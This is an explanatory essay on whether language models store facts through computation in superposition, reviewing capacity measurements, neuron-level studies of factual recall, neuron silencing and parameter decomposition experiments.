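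Stefan Heimersheim has argued that memorization in language models is probably computation in superposition. GPT-2 can recall many facts about people called Michael, but the vector for that word can't hold them all, because results from sparse autoencoders suggest that a vector holds only 30 to 100 active features at a time. The model must therefore look up the facts as it reads, for example by computing the AND of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" to get "basketball". Researchers generally assume that this happens in the MLP layers, the feed-forward layers that contain the neurons. If GPT-2 can recall more facts than it has neurons, it must compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

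The argument holds only if the facts outnumber the neurons, each fact needs its own nonlinear function, and the neurons, rather than some other part of the model, compute those functions.

### Counting facts by their information

Researchers have measured how much information a language model can memorize, although nobody has a list of the facts in one. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-family models on random data, which contain no general patterns to learn, and found that the models stored up to about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers of six widths trained on random labels.

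The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and 36,864 neurons. A fact whose answer is one of 4,096 equally likely options takes 12 bits to store. The table shows how many such facts the model would store per neuron if they filled 1 percent of its capacity.

| Data used to measure capacity | Bits per parameter | Facts per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| Synthetic facts | 2 | 5.6 |
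| Random data, GPT family | 3.6 | 10.1 |

The share of 1 percent is a guess, but even a small model could plausibly know more facts than it has neurons. A model may also learn less than its capacity allows. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a pretrained model, on random sequences. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per parameter within 16,000 training steps, but its capacity may be higher. For a smaller Qwen model, measured storage on the largest dataset was zero, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of the sequences but no single sequence well enough to count.

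For models that are full, the measurements rule out the simplest lookup table, in which each neuron stores one fact. Each neuron in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. If it stores one 12-bit fact, the layer holds about 0.008 bits per parameter, a hundredth of the lowest measurement. Storing 20 facts about one person in each neuron would raise this to 0.16, still too low. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, that trained models keep storing facts at close to the best possible rate as they grow. With one neuron per fact, the rate would fall in inverse proportion to width.

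But a model trained on ordinary text may store far fewer facts than it could, and it may store some of them in token embeddings or attention weights.

### Facts that don't need their own function

A neuron that fires on "Michael Jordan" could write his sport, team and birthplace into the residual stream at once. The model would then need one AND per person instead of one per fact. If GPT-2 stores 207,000 facts about 10,000 people, it would need only 10,000 ANDs, far fewer than its 36,864 neurons. The AND also need not include "sport", because a later step could pick out the sport.

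Storing facts may not require neurons. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, study a single d × d matrix that turns the vector for each subject into scores for all possible answers. Recall succeeds if the correct answer has the highest score. For random vectors and large d, they find that the maximum number of facts p satisfies p log p = d²/2, where log is the natural logarithm. With 768 dimensions, this allows about 28,700 facts, or 37 per dimension. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) proves the same limit.

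The matrix can recall facts because the correct answer only needs to score higher than the wrong ones. The best matrix raises each correct score just above the highest random score the wrong answers are likely to reach. Wrong answers can still score well above zero, so successful recall is a weaker condition than an accurate readout for every fact.

A linear store does require each person to have a separate vector. If the input is just the sum of a first name and a last name, then any linear score f satisfies

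f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so a linear score for basketball that is high for both of them must also be high for at least one of the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Some nonlinear step has to separate the real names from the swapped ones. But a random nonlinear layer can do that for all names at once, without having learned the AND of any particular first and last name, and a linear store can then hold the facts.

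*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for a model to recall facts without a separate function for each one. If the vector for a subject already encodes the subject's birthplace, occupation and other attributes, the neurons only have to select the requested one, and the same selector works for every subject.

In one experiment, one-layer transformers were trained on random facts with eight relations (such as birthplace) and up to 32,768 subjects. In one version, the MLP had a hidden width of 64. When training could adjust the subject vectors, the dimension needed for 95 percent accuracy grew only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. The largest case had 262,144 facts, or 4,096 per neuron, but the neurons don't need a separate function for each fact.

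To test whether the MLP was a selector, the researchers froze the trained network and drew a new set of random facts. They calculated new subject vectors that contained codes for the new answers. The frozen MLP recalled many of the new facts without further training, which a table of the old facts could not have done.

This is a serious objection to counting facts per neuron, but it applies less well to names like "Michael Jordan". Many people share each of those names, so no single token's embedding identifies the person. Earlier layers must combine the tokens into a vector for the person before a selector can use it. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such vectors at the last token of the subject's name in five language models. For people, a linear probe's score (the average of one over the correct answer's rank) rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. The attributes therefore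 become easier to read as the name passes through the model, but the probe doesn't show how the earlier layers add them.

### The search for athletes' sports

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this step neuron by neuron in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They isolated five consecutive MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, that received the sum of the vectors for an athlete's first and last names. These layers alone gave the correct sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

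The researchers first tested a simple form of sharing, in which many neurons independently compute ANDs of names and write every known fact about the athlete. It made three predictions that failed:

- Cutting the connections between the five layers should do little harm, because each neuron works directly from the names. In fact, it clearly reduced performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of removing individual neurons were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
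- The neurons that pass the sport to later attention heads should compute the AND themselves. The team compared each neuron's output for both names with its output for one name or neither. The neuron's own nonlinearity typically supplied only 23 percent of the AND, so most of it came from earlier layers.

They then considered a two-stage process in which the early layers turn each full name into a nearly random code, or hash, and the later layers look up the sport for that code. The evidence was mixed. The outputs of most of the layers had lost about 60 to 70 percent of the linear structure of the summed names, as expected from hashing. But probes could already read the sport after the early layers, and known names produced larger outputs than unknown ones. A pure hash would contain no information about sports and would treat known and unknown names alike.

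One neuron did have a recognizable role in identifying baseball players. It activated more strongly for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89 percent of the time, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

The researchers said they had mostly failed in their more ambitious aim. In a later post, Google DeepMind explained why a neuron-level account might not exist. Knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's. If a task consists only of such unrelated facts, no useful general concept connects them, so the network's intermediate results need not correspond to anything a person could name.

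The failure is not evidence against shared neurons, because a shared code for arbitrary facts could look just as disordered. The study also could not show a shortage of neurons, since it tested 1,500 facts in layers with about 33 neurons per fact. Its most useful result here is probably the low correlation across the nine facts about Jordan. This is evidence against one AND per person, which makes it harder to lower the count of functions from one per fact to one per person.

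The results also complicate the claim that a single layer computes the AND. If several layers compute it together, counting functions in one layer is inconclusive. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that language models recall facts by adding up several independent mechanisms, each of which favors the correct answer. None of them has to be accurate enough to recall the fact alone.

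Attention can store or select facts too. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a layer with one attention head per relation can replace their MLP selector. Heimersheim's argument therefore needs evidence about the MLP layers themselves, not just the total number of facts a model knows.

### When a lookup table becomes computation in superposition

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives an example of a literal lookup table, with three neurons for every possible subject-answer pair. The correct answer scores 4 and the other answers score 1. With 1,000 subjects and 100 answers, this takes 300,000 neurons.

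A much stronger version of the explanation spreads each table entry over many neurons. Google DeepMind's example is a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Each such neuron is a small table, and the network adds up thousands of them. Training only has to make the totals correct, so no individual neuron needs a meaning of its own.

In this form, the lookup table can't be tested as an alternative to shared neurons. Any network with a finite list of inputs is a sum of tables, whatever it has learned. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory that compares the input with stored examples and adds up the matching outputs. Both descriptions are compatible with separate neurons and with shared ones.

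Suppose 1,000 neurons store 5,000 name pairs, and each pair has a linear readout that is close to 1 for that pair and close to 0 for the others. The layer then computes 5,000 different nonlinear functions with 1,000 neurons, which is computation in superposition even though the content is a table of unrelated facts. The lookup table remains a competing explanation if each entry has its own neurons, if the input already separates the entries well enough for a linear map to store them, or if the layer ranks the answers correctly without an accurate readout for each entry.

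### Layers that store more facts than they have neurons

Dugan and colleagues show how a layer could rank answers correctly without accurate readouts. They give each possible answer a short code of random numbers. For each position in the code, a separate group of neurons outputs the correct number for every subject. A linear step then turns the code into a score for each answer. The code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers.

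Suppose there are 4,096 facts with different answers, 128 input dimensions and 40 positions in the code. Each position needs about 4,096/128 = 32 neurons, so 1,280 neurons store all the facts. The correct answer scores about 1. Wrong answers typically score about 0.18 above or below zero, and the highest reaches about 0.7. The correct answer still scores highest for almost every subject, but many readouts have large errors. All 4,096 scores are mixtures of the same 40 functions, so this layer fits the dense explanation.

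Garcia and colleagues use a different construction, with random weights in the first layer. Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input, and only the output weights depend on the facts. The signal for a stored fact is the square of the overlap between the input and the vector for that subject. The cross-talk from the other facts is at most about

C√(F log F / (md))

for F facts, m neurons and d dimensions, where C is a constant. The layer therefore works if F log F is small enough compared with md. This is the random-layer explanation applied to memory.

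Trained layers need fewer parameters than either construction. The one by Dugan and colleagues needs about 20 times as many parameters as a trained layer, or about 4 times as many if gradient descent sets the weights in both of its stages. The best version by Garcia and colleagues needs 6 to 10 times as many. Training evidently produces a better method, but these comparisons don't identify it.

Garcia and colleagues also trained layers with 16 to 256 neurons on 2,048 facts. Any of these layers that stores all the facts holds at least eight per neuron. This shows that training can fit more facts than neurons into one layer. But each subject had its own random vector, so the neurons didn't have to combine a first name with a last name, as a language model's neurons do for Michael Jordan.

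Placing such a layer in a transformer made the task harder. Attention delivers an imperfect copy of the subject's vector, and the transformer recalled facts reliably only when the correct answers scored clearly higher than the others. This creates some pressure during training to reduce the errors beyond what a correct ranking requires. The researchers also had to fix parts of the attention layer, because it could otherwise memorize the facts itself. All their results come from models with a single transformer layer.

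### Predictions that could separate the two accounts

Overall recall scores are unlikely to settle the question. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Across 16 dense models, model size and the number of published works on a topic explained 60 percent of the variation in the quality of the answers. This fits an account in which frequent facts have a stronger signal and larger models have less interference. But a lookup table that stores the most frequent entries first, and has room for more of them in a larger model, would show the same trends. Smith and colleagues say that their data don't rule out other explanations.

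Errors on unseen name pairs would be more informative. If each known person has separate neurons, "Michael Duncan" might weakly activate the neurons for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, because it shares a name with each, but it should not activate those for someone with neither name. If people share neurons, the unseen pair could also produce attributes of an unrelated person whose codeword overlaps with the active neurons. The test should check which person the neurons indicate, because two neurons can detect that a pair is wrong without identifying anyone, as in the name-pair network described earlier.

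Mistakes on known facts should also differ. With separate neurons, a fact that doesn't fit is missing, and the model has to give a common answer instead. With shared neurons, the wrong answer should come from a fact with an overlapping code. The formula of Garcia and colleagues predicts the worst errors when a subject activates other stored facts whose answers also resemble one another. As they crowded the vectors together in their constructed layers, the predicted margins stayed close to the measured ones.

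Ravfogel and colleagues used errors this way to distinguish facts stored in subject vectors from facts stored in the weights. They trained networks with too few dimensions for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Between 78 and 84 percent of the errors gave the right subject's answer to the wrong question, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. Chance would produce 0.37 percent. They then froze the subject vectors at random values, which forced the facts into the weights. Only 39 percent of errors were then of this kind, compared with 84 percent in a similarly accurate network with trained vectors. The same comparison in a language model would help show whether its MLP layers select facts or store them.

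Another test is to cue several facts at once by giving the layer an even mixture of the vectors for n people. If the mixture has a fixed length, each person's signal in the construction of Garcia and colleagues falls to 1/n. With cross-talk of up to 0.3, the layer could reliably recall three facts (signals of 0.33) but not four (signals of 0.25). Storing more facts increases the cross-talk, so it should lower this limit. If the facts used separate neurons, the limit would depend on the neurons' thresholds but not on how many other facts the layer stores.

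An MLP layer processes each token separately and usually receives only one name at a time, so training does little to prepare it for mixtures of names. Failure on a mixture of two names would therefore not refute shared neurons. A more useful test would measure how the number of names the layer can handle at once changes as the number of stored facts grows.

Random facts are best for counting the functions a layer computes, because the experimenter knows that no rule connects them. Real facts often follow what Google DeepMind calls rules of thumb. For example, the plural of most English nouns ends in "s", so only the exceptions need memorizing. A layer can get many of the regular cases right with one function, so counting correct answers would exaggerate the number of functions.

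Comparing random and structured facts provides a further test. Specifying one of 16 possible answers takes 4 bits, while specifying one of 4,096 takes 12, so a layer that shares its weights efficiently could store up to three times as many facts with 16 possible answers. A layer with one neuron per fact would store the same number either way, because an answer with fewer bits doesn't free any neurons. A large increase would be evidence against one neuron per fact, but the dense construction of Dugan and colleagues would also produce one, since its codes get shorter when there are fewer possible answers.

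## Removing one function at a time

The tests of factual recall compare a layer's inputs with its outputs. A more direct approach is to remove part of the layer and see which functions fail.

### Readable functions and used functions

A function can be readable from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it, as with the pairwise ANDs in a random layer.

The same problem affects features that stand out in a model's activations. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder in which 593 dictionary entries clustered around one direction, along which the activations varied strongly. But replacing the activations along this direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output.

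To show that a network uses a function, a researcher has to disturb the function and measure the network's own output. A new readout fitted after the disturbance might recover the function from information that the remaining neurons still carry but the network doesn't use.

### The ideal experiment

An ideal experiment would start with a list of functions longer than the number of neurons in the layer. For each function, the researcher would:

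1. Measure the network's error on inputs that need the function.
2. Use the weights or separate data to identify the neurons that the function depends on.
3. Predict the damage to every other function from the number of neurons it shares with this one.
4. Silence the neurons and measure the error of every function on the list.

The result is a table with a row for each removal and a column for each function. If the functions share neurons, the table should have large losses on its diagonal and small losses elsewhere that grow with the overlap between the functions' neurons. Silencing the same number of random neurons is a useful control, because any large disturbance might harm the whole network.

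Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim swapped codewords in their 50-neuron network but reported no experiment that silenced them. The numbers below are rough predictions, based on their averages, of what silencing codewords should do.

Each of the 100 features uses about 5.5 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to about 10.9 codewords. The neurons of one feature therefore have about 60 codeword memberships in total. The feature itself accounts for 5.5 of these, and the other 99 features account for the remaining 54.5. A feature therefore shares an average of about 0.55 neurons with each other feature, or a tenth of an average codeword.

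Silencing one feature's neurons should therefore remove that feature and, on average, a tenth of each other feature's codeword. The damage would be uneven, because the average loss is about half a neuron and a codeword can only lose whole neurons. If no two codewords share more than one neuron, about 54 features lose one neuron each and about 45 lose none. An affected feature loses roughly 18 percent of its response, so an input of 1 produces about 0.66 instead of 0.81.

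The apparent size of the damage depends on the measure. When an affected feature has an input of 1, the squared error at its own output roughly triples, and the fourth power of the error rises about tenfold. The share of the response that a feature loses is easier to compare across networks than either error.

| How a layer of 50 neurons works | Silencing one neuron | Silencing the neurons of one function |
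|---|---|---|
| Each neuron serves one function | One function disappears | One function disappears |
| Each neuron adds two inputs and serves both | Two functions disappear | Two functions disappear |
| Sparse codewords, as in the fourth-power network | About 11 functions lose 18 percent of their response | One function disappears and about 54 others lose 18 percent |
| Every neuron serves every function equally | All functions lose 2 percent | Impossible without silencing the whole layer; five or six neurons cost every function about 11 percent |

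Damage spread evenly across functions is the hardest result to interpret. The network that Newgas trained on pairwise ANDs should show it, because each AND depends on all 1,000 neurons. But a layer that computes only a few functions and mixes them into many outputs could show it too. If no function disappears selectively, that is evidence against sparse codewords but not against computation in superposition in general.

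### Neurons that detect phrases

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for shared neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short texts ending with it and 8,000 ending with a word pair that contained only one of its words. They then trained probes that could use only a few neurons.

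Many single neurons distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from texts containing only one of its words, but on a wider sample of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven". For "social security", the summed activations of three neurons in the same layer separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other observed word combinations.

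This looks like a codeword of three neurons. Two-word phrases are also well suited to sharing neurons, because the text up to any token ends with only one of them, so two phrases never activate the same neuron at the same token.

But Gurnee and colleagues only read these neurons and did not silence them, so the results don't show whether the models depend on them. The study also falls short of the full claim in other ways:

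- It covers 21 phrases, while each layer of the one-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons. For the claim that features outnumber neurons, the researchers rely on a general argument, for example that GPT-3 probably knows about more people than its 5 million neurons.
- The probes apply a cutoff, so a weighted sum of "social" and "security" could pass for an AND.
- As Shi and colleagues point out, the phrase might be a combination of finer features. Each of the three neurons could then detect a different property, and "social security" could simply have all three.
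- Single neurons were better detectors than random directions in the same trained layer, but the researchers report no comparison with an untrained model.

A direct test would be to silence the three "social security" neurons and measure the model's predictions after different phrases. If the phrases share neurons, the predictions should get much worse after "social security" and slightly worse after phrases that use one of the three neurons. They should stay the same after phrases that use none.

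Gurnee and colleagues did silence neurons of other kinds. In the middle layers they found neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text, Go code or patents. Silencing the French neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8 percent and left other contexts nearly unchanged. A private neuron would produce this pattern. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, silencing a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

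They also silenced neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, with very little effect on the model's answers. The researchers suggest that an earlier layer had already computed the fact, or that other neurons duplicated it. In either case, removing one neuron at a time would not reveal the function.

### Removing pieces of the weights

Neurons may be the wrong thing to remove. Shi and colleagues report that about 1,500 neurons are needed to account for half of Pythia-70M's behavior on subject-verb agreement. If every function uses the whole layer, no set of neurons serves only one function.

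Parameter decomposition removes pieces of the weights instead. It looks for components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed on any one input. In the attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues, each component is as large as the whole network, which takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced memory use with rank-one components, each of which belongs to a single weight matrix, reads one direction and writes one direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then added a search for the most damaging removals.

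In the two later methods, training finds the components by repeatedly weakening them:

1. A second network assigns every component an importance between 0 and 1 on each input. For a language model, it does this at each token.
2. The importance sets a minimum strength. A component with importance 1 stays at full strength, one with importance 0.7 can have any strength from 0.7 to 1, and one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
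3. The stochastic method picks the strengths at random within these limits. The 2026 method also searches for the strengths that change the network's output most.
4. Training adjusts the components and their importances to keep the output the same while making as few components important as possible.

The output has to stay the same under every combination of removals of the unimportant components, which is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose two components push the output equally far in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to treat both as important. The rule also blocks a trivial solution in which every training input has its own component, because components made for other inputs would distort the output whenever they were partly switched on.

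The methods have done well on toy networks whose mechanisms are known. Shi and colleagues report that the attribution-based method recovered the correct mechanisms in several, including one with features in superposition and one with functions spread across layers. But one of the main test networks, the original compressed computation network, turned out not to compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to replace it with their fourth-power network.

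A correct decomposition of that network's input weights should have 100 components, each containing one feature's weights to the 50 neurons. Unlike silencing neurons, removing one component should eliminate its feature without damaging the others, because they would keep all their neurons. Finding the expected effects in both experiments would show that the functions have separate weights but share neurons.

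### Why components are not functions

A decomposition can contain more components than the rank of the matrix. For example, a 50 × 100 matrix has rank at most 50, but it can be written as the sum of 100 rank-one components, each with one of the matrix's columns and zeros elsewhere. A surplus of components is therefore not evidence that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports that parameter decomposition finds 100 components in the input matrix of the original compressed computation network, one for each input. That is at least twice the matrix's rank, even though this network does not compute in superposition. The 100 components show only that the matrix has separate weights for each input. The same split would work in a layer without ReLUs, because the weights for an inactive input have no effect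 on the output.

The paper's main contribution is a way to search for a few chosen functions. When the method targeted only inputs 5, 10 and 15, it found exactly the three matching components, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. Finding one function's weights in order to remove them would therefore take less training.

A count of components can also underestimate the number of functions a network computes. The network that Newgas trained computes 4,950 ANDs but reads only 100 inputs, so its input weights can be split into just 100 components. None of these components belongs to a single AND, so removing one would eliminate all 99 ANDs that involve its input.

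Bushnaq and colleagues describe another way to undercount. In a hand-designed network, 64 circuits share layers of width 21, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that start or end at the same neurons, so each group's weights add up to a single rank-one component. Minimizing only the number of important components per input does not favor separating the eight circuits.

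The researchers therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which a component is important. Suppose each of eight circuits is active on 100 inputs in a batch. One merged component has a penalty of 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,700, while eight separate components have a total penalty of 800 × log₂ 101, or about 5,300, so separating the circuits now gives a lower penalty. The researchers also saw signs of merging in real decompositions, where some components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

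### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 components, but only about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The number in use stayed nearly constant when they varied the limit from half to four times its original value, so it is not just a product of the limit they chose.

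The component counts give little sign that the model computes more functions than it has neurons. Each layer has 3,072 neurons and six weight matrices, each with a rank of at most 768. The four layers use 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 components, all below the combined maximum rank of 4,608. In the two middle layers, the total is also below the number of neurons. A single matrix in the first or last layer could still have more components than its rank. Because a few components can feed many functions, even a low count does not refute computation in superposition.

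Some removals were selective. In the second layer, removing one component of the query weights, which help decide where the model directs its attention, greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query components had little effect. The component spans several attention heads, so removing one head would not have isolated it. But it was important at about 97 percent of tokens, so it is not one of the rarely needed functions that could share neurons with little interference.

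Other removals should have been harmless but weren't. Removing all components except those with an importance above 0 raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Searching for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components had a much larger effect. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 if they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

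The obvious explanation for the failure is that the method has not found the right components, but computation in superposition could also cause part of it. Inactive circuits produce a little interference, which normally mostly cancels, and a search can pick the removals that make it add up. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical case in which requiring complete robustness would rule out a decomposition that seems correct, and they don't know how much robustness to require. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also cautions that removing a part does not purely measure its causal effect, because the parts of a model interact.

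Testing the method on a network with known interference would help separate these explanations, but Shi and colleagues point out that no one has done this. Moving to larger models won't settle the matter. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends parameter decomposition to Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows the correct components of a model like that.
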